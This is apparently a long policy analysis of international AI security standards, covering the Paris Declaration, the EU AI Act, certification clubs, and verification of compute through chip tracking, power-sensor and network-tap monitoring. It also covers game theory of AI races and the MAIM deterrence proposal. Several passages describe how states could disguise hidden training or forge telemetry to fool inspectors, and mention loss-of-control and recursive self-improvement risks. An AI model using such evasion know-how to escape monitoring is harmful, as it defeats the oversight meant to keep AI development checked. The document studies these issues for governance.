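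Political leaders went a little further in Paris on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as signatories. They commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publishing non-sensitive findings. The developers among them commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. All signatories commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems. However, they set up no new body or channel for this, and recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

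The French presidency's announcement set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussion. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Governments left enforcement to national law in both Paris and San Francisco.

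### A treaty with an exemption for security

The Council of Europe's binding convention on AI requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess its risks, give people a way to complain, and report regularly to a conference of the parties. No court can fine a state under the convention, and if two states disagree about what it means, they have to settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful method they both choose.

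The exemptions matter more for AI security. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It therefore sets no rule on human command of military decisions, and a government could claim the national security exemption for a laboratory working with its intelligence services. European democracies and their close partners negotiated the convention, and they still kept security out of it. This is a problem for the allies-only view, because it suggests that governments want to keep their freedom of action in this field even among allies.

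### Penalties under domestic law

Allies' strongest enforcement tool is the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. These duties correspond to three of the five kinds of standard: testing, reporting incidents and protecting weights. The Act doesn't limit how much compute a developer may use.

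Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For AI practices that the Act prohibits, the ceiling is 7 percent. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. All of this applies to foreign companies, including Chinese ones, that offer models in the EU.

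The Act has large gaps too. It does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could let software make its targeting decisions without breaking the Act. The Commission may also struggle to use its powers. Chatham House puts the EU's budget for implementing and enforcing the Act at €1 billion, compared with an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 alone. It adds that regulators mostly depend on what developers choose to report or let them see, and that fear of an American backlash has helped push the EU towards a softer approach.

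American companies face much weaker enforcement at home. On 29 September 2026, the six companies that have promised the White House outside audits signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers audits, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Some states have gone further, though Trump has tried to stop them from regulating AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers that fail to publish a safety framework or report critical incidents.

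The Commission could therefore fine OpenAI for failing to report a serious incident, while Washington could only express disappointment. Because most of the leading Western laboratories are American, a common allied standard would need an American law behind it to be properly enforceable, and the federal government has not passed one.

### A standard among friends does not bind China

Allies want AI security standards largely because of threats from outside the alliance. China has not signed any of these documents, and its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing what VOA paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings". China's absence matters more for some standards than for others.

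| Standard | What allies gain without China | What they can't get without China |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Fewer places where spies and criminals can steal allied models | Better protection of Chinese models against criminals |
| Testing before release | Some control over models sold in their markets, including Chinese ones | Tests of models that Chinese developers use only at home |
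| Notifying incidents | Earlier warning of failures that start in an allied country | Warning of failures that start in China |
| Keeping humans in command of military decisions | Fewer accidents in joint operations | Any assurance about Chinese forces |
| Limiting training or computing power | Slower development in allied countries | A slower rival |

Of the five kinds of standard, those for protecting model weights best fit the claim that only allies can enforce common standards, at least for defences against states. A thief needs only one badly guarded copy of a model, so when a developer runs its models in several countries, each country depends on the others' defences. Unlike rivals, allies mostly want each other's defences to hold, and they benefit even if China does nothing.

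A limit on compute is at the other extreme. If allies capped their own training runs and China did not, they would give up their lead. They could try to hold China back with chip controls at the same time, as Amodei proposes, but the cap would then work only as well as the controls did. A rule on human command has a similar problem. Britain is not worried that French software will attack it, and a commander who fears being slower than China's army won't be much reassured to know that French strikes also need a person's approval.

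### Allies disagree about rules and trade

The second objection is that the allies don't agree on what to enforce. Only Japan and the United Kingdom appear on both the Paris list and the original San Francisco list. The governments in Paris wanted common evaluation and risk management. But in June, nearly three dozen countries signed a Pax Silica statement committing them to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Even in Paris, Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

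Trade also divides the allies. Some EU members worry that US rules are too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy, 凤凰网 reports. In December, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that "we have seen the United States and China restrict access to advanced technologies" and called for investment where the risks of dependency are greatest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Europe has started trying to reduce its need for foreign chips, which would make threats to withhold them less effective.

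The way Washington picks its partners makes discipline even harder. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the United States favours allies that control strategic bottlenecks in the chip industry. Expelling those members would hurt the group most. If the Netherlands neglected a common standard, for example, cutting it off would put the supply of ASML's chipmaking machines at risk. The United States would be harder still to punish, because its allies depend on its chips, its models and often its army.

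Allied enforcement is still possible. American and European governments have enforced common rules on medicines and aviation through decades of trade disputes. But they agreed on what made an aircraft safe before they recognised each other's certificates, and no comparable agreement exists on what makes an AI model safe enough to release.

### Starting small with a club

Supporters reply that a standard doesn't need everyone at the start. A few countries can form a club whose benefits give outsiders a reason to join. The economist William Nordhaus made this argument about climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model, a fairly small tariff on imports from non-members is enough to hold together a large group of countries that cut their emissions.

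Pax Silica already offers some rewards of this kind. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes a platform meant to speed shipments of technology between trusted partners through pre-approval and cargo checks. Faster customs clearance would benefit chip importers. But members do not currently have to meet a security standard to qualify as trusted, so the reward does not help enforce one.

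Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) worked out how to connect the two in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. It would work in four steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and enforces them against its own companies.
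3. The organisation checks whether the state's oversight meets the standards, and certifies the state if it does.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

A state might have to adopt both trade restrictions to be certified itself, which would stop members from undercutting the club by trading with outsiders. The design has a practical advantage over the MIRI treaty because international inspectors would mainly examine regulators and have less need to look inside laboratories. It also builds on allies' existing domestic penalties. The EU could perhaps qualify with a version of its AI Act, while the United States would need considerably more than the White House Accord.

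Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities, and the United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home country fails to meet the agency's standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is a closer match for a club that starts small. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and China joined in 2007. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, which banks and investors take into account even though the task force's recommendations are not a treaty. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after it went on the list.

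That history also shows the limits of a club's power. In 2016 the task force rated the United States non-compliant on transparency about who owns companies, a central requirement, but never put the country on the grey list. An AI club would face the same temptation to excuse its most important member.

Certification has weaknesses of its own. It covers only civilian AI, so it would leave out military decisions. Customs officers would also have trouble telling whether AI from an uncertified country had helped to design a washing machine. The import ban would be a credible threat against a small economy, but much less so against China, the largest trading partner of many of the countries that would have to impose it. A narrower ban on only AI models and services from uncertified countries might work better, since customers could replace those more easily than all the goods they buy from China.

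Under the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues designed, non-allies such as China could also apply. China would have a reason to apply if enough of its customers were members of the club. The members would then have to decide whether to believe Chinese regulators' reports on their own country's laboratories.

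## Can compliance be checked without giving away secrets?

The United States and China have little use for reports from each other's regulators unless they can check them. Verification is how one state finds out whether another is keeping a rule. People who want binding agreements between rivals think engineers can build good enough checks for AI. People who would rely only on allies doubt it, because a check thorough enough to catch cheating might also reveal secrets the other side could use.

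### Why inspection can rule out a deal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep paying for arms races when they could often reach the same outcome by negotiating. Fear of cheating is only part of their answer. A state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting the other side inspect, but the inspectors would also see things the state wants to keep secret.

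Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that wants to stop it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The watching state either takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers terms.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept the terms.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to pay for a secret weapons programme, which has some chance of succeeding in that round.
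4. The watching state may then get a signal that the other is cheating. The signal is more likely if the other state is open to inspection. It can miss cheating, but it never gives a false alarm.

A deal offers the second state better terms for as long as it complies. Suppose that a secret programme costs the state 2 units a round and has a 10 percent chance of success, that success would leave the state 100 units better off than getting caught, and that the deal is worth 20 units to it. A round of cheating brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 100 − 2, or 8 units. The state loses the 20 units if the programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the other side catches it first. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the total chance of losing the deal reaches 40 percent, which requires a one-in-three chance of detection per round. Inspections have to be better if the state can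 arm faster. With a 20 percent chance of success, the expected gain would be 18 units, and the chance of detection would have to be seven in eight.

That sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because inspectors learn things that would help their own country in a conflict. Beyond a certain point, the inspecting state would do better by attacking or out-arming the other than by keeping the deal. The inspected state knows this and won't open up that far. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both states, and this transparency-security trade-off prevents a deal.

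Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Technical verification matters so much for AI because engineers may be able to reduce what an inspection reveals, even though they can't reduce the temptation. Their result assumes that enough access makes detection certain, which is less obviously true of software than of missiles.

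Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that the regime feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could therefore never reassure the world that Iraq had complied, which contributed to the war of 2003. States do sometimes take the risk, and in a 2026 book Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can lead adversaries to gamble on an agreement with intensive verification.

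### Why AI looks like a bad case

The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is more severe for some technologies than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They assessed how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy have adopted it. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, so spies can count battleships without going aboard. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but a nuclear plant holds few other secrets, so states could accept inspectors there.

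Arms control has almost always failed when a technology was widely used and its military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart, as with cyber weapons and drones. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Inspectors might be able to tell whether a system was military only from its source code, and a state that revealed its code could expose many other weapons and products that use similar software.

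Their argument is strong for weapons but weaker for some other AI standards. A cap on training would apply to a chatbot and a targeting system alike, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from other computing, which is easier than distinguishing military from civilian work. The second problem remains, because a data centre that trains models may also hold a company's most valuable weights, its customers' data and an army's workloads.

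*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes two more differences from nuclear inspection. Uranium enriched for a bomb stays enriched, but a chip carries no physical trace of what it computed in the past. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by estimating how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly.

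### Finding the chips

Most proposals start by counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could begin immediately, but the inspectors would learn exactly how much computing power a country had and where it was, which would be useful in a war.

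Alternatively, servers around the world could send a chip signals and time its replies to work out roughly where it was. This would reveal much less. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-funded government from extracting the key.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for checks under a treaty. It rates live video tours directed by an auditor as a relatively established but also relatively invasive method.

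The count would begin with large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, but could match only 15 percent of the total to a particular data centre. Hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably do better. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones.

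Satellites can find data centres without anyone's permission, so the inspected state reveals nothing it could have kept hidden. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, which distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller sites.

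Whether that is good enough depends on how much computation the rule allows. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI treaty's threshold for banning training, in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in nearly four months. Satellites could therefore help a lot in policing a high limit but very little in policing a low one. A state could also spread a large run across several small sites. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first check to fail as developers learn to get the same results with less compute.

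### Seeing what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre does not show what happens inside it, so the obvious next step is to send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and confirm that a hall is switched off, but they can't see what a running chip is computing.

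A visit also exposes more than any other method. Inspectors would see the layout, the cabling, the staff and the security routines, and some inspectors might be spies. Engineers have therefore looked for devices that could do most of the inspecting while recording only what the agreement requires.

**Features built into chips.** Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which lets someone run a program on private data without seeing the data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organisations could inspect code together and then run it on data that each wanted to keep from the others. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today. But chipmakers designed confidential computing to protect commercial secrets, and Harack would not rely on it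 if the United States or China tried hard to break in. China would also have to trust security features designed by an American company.

Ammann and others have proposed a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, watch the data going in and out, and block any computation that broke the rules. It would check compliance on the spot, so it would not need to send details of the work to anyone. If someone tampered with it, it would disable the chip. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues still listed designing and making suitable devices of this general kind as an open problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

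A cruder option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that a model writes for its users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train a model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, and existing technology would need only minor modifications.

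A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs one. In 2026, several groups tested whether power sensors could detect this difference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded it handling 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

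The researchers then disguised training in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had never seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding a rule raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheat would need more time or more chips.

The chip's own power readings can work about as well as the probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used such readings to detect training, even when operators tried to hide it. But the operator controls the software that reports these readings and could forge them, whereas the probe would belong to the inspectors.

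The probe, too, could expose secrets while detecting cheating. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's structure and even its weights. But detection hardly suffered when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 measurements. A deliberately coarse sensor might therefore catch training while recording less that a spy could use, though they did not test how much a coarse recording would leak.

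In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a different method on the same type of chip. The software learned what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

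However, this only works if the original recording is trustworthy. When Kimpson added some training to the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training and show no sign of failing. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, so the method would still require people in the building. Kimpson also used only one chip and a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than any leading model.

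**Network taps.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world and calculate a hash of everything that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data in case inspectors asked for a check.

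The design does not need a processor that both countries trust, because each side would use its own equipment. Simple optical splitters would let the operator see everything sent to the inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus some fairly cheap parts. The tap would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden training run out of the building, provided that someone also watched the site for hidden transmitters, but it would not stop the run itself.

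### Running the work again

Hashes prove that an operator has not changed its records since hashing them, but the records could have been false from the start. Inspectors could therefore pick some of the declared work at random and have the operator run it again in a place both sides trust. If the results match, the records are probably accurate. The inspectors would then add up the declared work and check whether enough chip time was left over for a forbidden training run.

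Checking a fairly small sample of records can be enough to detect false ones. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however much work the data centre does. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how much hidden computation could be consistent with a given power reading. According to Kimpson's later paper, that estimate becomes much tighter once inspectors can re-run the declared work.

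The operator would have to bring its weights, code and data to the site of the check. Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both countries would oversee, from which only the result of each check could leave. This would also protect the inspectors' secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons might contain dangerous information, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

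Such a building is unlikely to exist soon. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Repeating an AI system's work exactly is also difficult, because the results can differ slightly each time. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences, and a cheat could try to hide something in them.

### Asking the people who work there

A large secret project needs many people, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These methods need little new technology and could start soonest. They can reveal things that no sensor would, such as a new training method or an order to hide an accident. Coe and Vaynman recount that American intelligence learned about hidden parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

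The same example shows why a treaty could not rely on whistleblowers alone, because nobody can plan when a defection will happen. Baker and colleagues say effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A worker who helps inspectors could also reveal more than the agreement requires.

These methods would probably work better against the United States than against China. American journalists often publish leaks about AI companies, while a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would risk prison. Washington could reasonably demand more technical checks to make up for this, but Beijing could reasonably see those demands as spying.

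### How long it would take

Baker and colleagues combine the technical and human methods into six layers: features on chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They drew on 18 expert interviews and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But many of the devices don't exist yet, and they expect that a cheat could evade the technical layers until there is substantial progress.

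*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort, which would include special hardware in data centres and a neutral facility for checks. The paper deliberately assumes difficult conditions: developers could train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, training methods would improve quickly, armies and spies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work.

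Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, but they say the vast majority of the methods they studied still need years of research. Until then, governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. That is the concession a rival will be most reluctant to make, but Scher and Thiergart simply assume the political will for it exists.

Agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it looks because they share contributors. Scher contributed to Harack's report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both Harack's and Baker's. All three teams are also estimating what engineers could build. The 2026 tests support one of their claims, that power use can reveal training on a single chip.

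### Applying the checks to each standard

**Limiting compute** is the most promising of the five standards to verify, because large data centres are hard to hide. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for operations that use thousands of chips for months. The layers would suit a cap on the largest runs, but not the much lower limits in the MIRI treaty.

**Testing before release** raises three questions: whether the developer tested the same model that it released, whether it ran the test honestly, and whether the test measures the danger. Confidential computing and hashes could in principle answer the first two without revealing the weights. The third is hard to answer even for a government testing its own companies' models. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that, as of 2026, AI abilities are still advancing faster than people's ability to test them. Inspectors would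 also have to watch data centres for models that developers use only internally.

**Incident notification** needs a different kind of check, because a state breaks the rule by staying silent. Only a leak or a spy would reveal an accident that stayed inside the other country. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify shared systems for detecting AI emergencies, but might be able to in five years. A government may want to hide the information that would prove an incident harmless, such as the logs of a military AI system.

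**Protecting weights** suffers most from the transparency-security trade-off. Good security hides the details an inspector would need to judge whether a laboratory had reached SL5, including how its network fits together, who has access, how it detects intruders and which weaknesses it has not fixed. The same details would help a thief. A network tap might later show that someone had copied the weights, but it would put a device that the rival had helped to design inside the laboratory's most sensitive network. Governments could reveal more about SL3, for example by publishing the rules that laboratories must follow to protect against criminals, but the rival still would not know whether the laboratories obeyed them.

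**Whether humans remain in command** is about as hard to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step after inspectors leave. Letting a rival read the code would reveal how the weapon finds its targets. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and expect it to be only "limited" after five years of work.

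Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't verify a rival's capabilities, they should agree on limits to how those capabilities are used. A ban on certain attacks is easier to monitor than a ban on certain software, because the victim sees the attack. This could help with incidents that cross borders. It is less useful for checking human command, since the victim of a strike can't tell whether an officer approved it. In either case, states would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

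### A test that could settle the dispute

For large training runs, the disagreement is mostly about engineering, so an experiment could settle much of it. The experiment would need a data centre with several thousand chips doing ordinary commercial work for a few months, taps and sensors installed there, and a separate facility for re-running samples of the work. Two teams, each with the skills and budget of a national intelligence agency, would then attack the verification system, which would pass only if both failed. One team would operate the data centre and try to complete a forbidden training run without the inspectors noticing. The other would pose as inspectors and try to steal weights or research secrets through the verification equipment.

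It would also have to avoid producing more false alarms than inspectors could handle. If each of 10,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. Software could probably discard most of these by keeping only the alarms that many chips raised at the same time, but someone has to show that this works when an expert is trying to fool it.

The United States and Britain could hold a first trial, since their companies and institutes already share this kind of work. But a success between allies would not convince Beijing. Chinese and American engineers would each have to take the devices apart, and each government would want to choose its own attackers. The two countries could use an ordinary commercial model so that neither risked a real secret.

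If the team posing as inspectors managed to steal the weights, no government would allow the equipment near its best laboratories. If the other team managed to hide its training run, supporters of a cap would have to accept a limit high enough for satellites and spies to detect violations. If both teams failed, sceptics could no longer argue that checking a rival's large data centres necessarily gives away its secrets, but they could still object that some data centres might remain undiscovered.

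## What would make a violator pay?

Suppose inspectors discover that one of the two rivals is training a model that an agreement forbids. The other government has to choose a response, which the violator will have tried to guess before starting. The more tempting cheating is, the more severe the response has to be.

### Fear and greed

Game theorists use two games to describe the temptation to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), players in a stag hunt defect (here, race) out of fear, while those in a prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. A state that would race only out of fear therefore needs evidence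 that its rival is holding back, and one that would also race out of greed needs to expect a penalty as well.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the same model of an AI race can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. Suppose that arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of arriving first from 50 to 75 percent. Its expected gain is then 2, but speeding up also exposes both countries to a danger such as losing control of the system. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if that danger lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 2,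 and in a stag hunt if it lowers it by more.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. States would race for a decisive military advantage, but a technology powerful enough to defeat a nuclear power could also destroy the state that built it, and rivals might go to war to stop its development. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be one in two, so states need less certainty from inspectors when they think a race would be much worse than mutual restraint.

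That helps only if governments see the danger in the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always race get 68 points each if nothing goes wrong, while two careful players get 59 each. The players would have no reason to agree on restraint unless racing carried more than about a 13 percent risk of losing everything. Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests that he is thinking mainly about the gains from winning. A rule between rivals should therefore work even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does.

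### When a rule enforces itself

Rivals who expect to deal with each other for years have one penalty available without any court, which is to stop cooperating. Whether it is enough depends on five quantities:

- **b** is what a state gets in each period while the agreement holds.
- **p** is what it gets in each period after the agreement collapses.
- **g** is the extra gain from cheating in each period.
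- **q** is the chance in each period that the other side detects the cheating.
- **d** is the discount factor, or how much a state values a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. At 0.9, it values next period's payoff 10 percent less.

A state that cheats for one period gains g. With probability q the other side catches it and withdraws for good, so the state gets p instead of b in every later period. Losing b − p in every period, starting with the next one, is equivalent to losing d(b − p)/(1 − d) today. A state that escapes detection faces the same choice again, so if cheating for one period doesn't pay, cheating until caught doesn't pay either. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

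g ≤ d · q · (b − p) / (1 − d)

If d = 0.9 and b − p = 1, losing one unit in every future period is equivalent to losing 9 units today. With a 50 percent chance of detection per period, the agreement can hold as long as the gain from cheating is no more than 4.5 units per period. With a 10 percent chance, the limit falls to 0.9. Poor inspection may therefore be enough to enforce a rule if states gain little by breaking it and value the agreement.

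The threat to withdraw also has to be believable. It is believable in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because a state whose rival is racing prefers to race too. The Leuven race model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes an exception, where a leader that pauses even while the laggard races can't credibly threaten to resume.

Future punishment deters less if the agreement may soon stop mattering. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would arrive only once, and the game would end when it did. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year of an event after which the agreement no longer matters. Even if cheating had no effect on who benefited from that event, the effective discount factor would fall from 0.9 to 0.72. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the tolerable gain would fall from 4.5 to about 1.3. A known end date would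 be worse, because neither side would have a reason to comply in the last period of a prisoner's dilemma. Neither could then reward compliance in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so neither side would comply at all.

### When punishment comes too late

The calculation so far assumes that once the agreement collapses, the violator is no better off than if both sides had raced from the beginning, but a secret head start would leave it better off. If that lead is valuable enough to raise p to b, the violator loses nothing when the agreement collapses. The tolerable gain is then zero whatever the chance of detection, so even a state that was certain to get caught would cheat.

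This is the breakout problem. Inspectors can still help, but only if they catch the violator early enough for someone to stop it before it gains the lead.

Less extreme leads weaken the penalty without removing it. Suppose each period is a year and a lead lets the violator keep getting b for a while after the collapse, before its payoff falls to p. With a 50 percent chance of detection per year, a six-month lead reduces the tolerable gain only from 4.5 to about 4.3, while a ten-year lead reduces it to about 1.6. A short lead is therefore a serious problem mainly if the leader can use it to do something permanent, such as disabling its rival's nuclear forces.

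Of the five kinds of AI security standard, limits on training or compute are the most exposed to breakout. Hiding an accident or skipping a test would rarely bring a lasting lead, although a state that stole a leading model could catch up quickly. If a breach of a rule on human command comes to light only in a war, the two countries will have little cooperation left to withdraw as punishment.

### The responses open to states

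The simplest response to a violation is to withdraw from the agreement, which a state can do without anyone's permission. But if that state then has to rebuild teams and restart training, the violator keeps its head start in the meantime.

Sanctions would lower p for the violator, but they also hurt the state that imposes them. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China replied with 125 percent. A month later they agreed to cut both steeply. Governments that couldn't tolerate those costs for long would struggle to convince each other that they'd keep similar sanctions in place for years. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Sanctions are more plausible for smaller breaches, such as failing to report an accident.

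Denying chips to a violator would also slow its AI development, which makes it a better response to breakout. However, the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it can only threaten to tighten those controls or offer to relax them.

The last resort is sabotage or force. A successful attack could stop a project before it produced a lasting lead, which later punishment could not do, but it could also start a war.

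### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a deterrence proposal around this last resort in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

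The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so no great power would let a rival get that far if it could prevent it. Leading AI projects are easy to attack because they need enormous data centres and fragile supply chains, and many laboratories have weak security. A state that sought dominance through AI should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project, and this expectation should discourage it from trying.

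States would respond in steps, starting with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Beyond that, they could threaten things unrelated to AI. They would discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and build their successors without human help.

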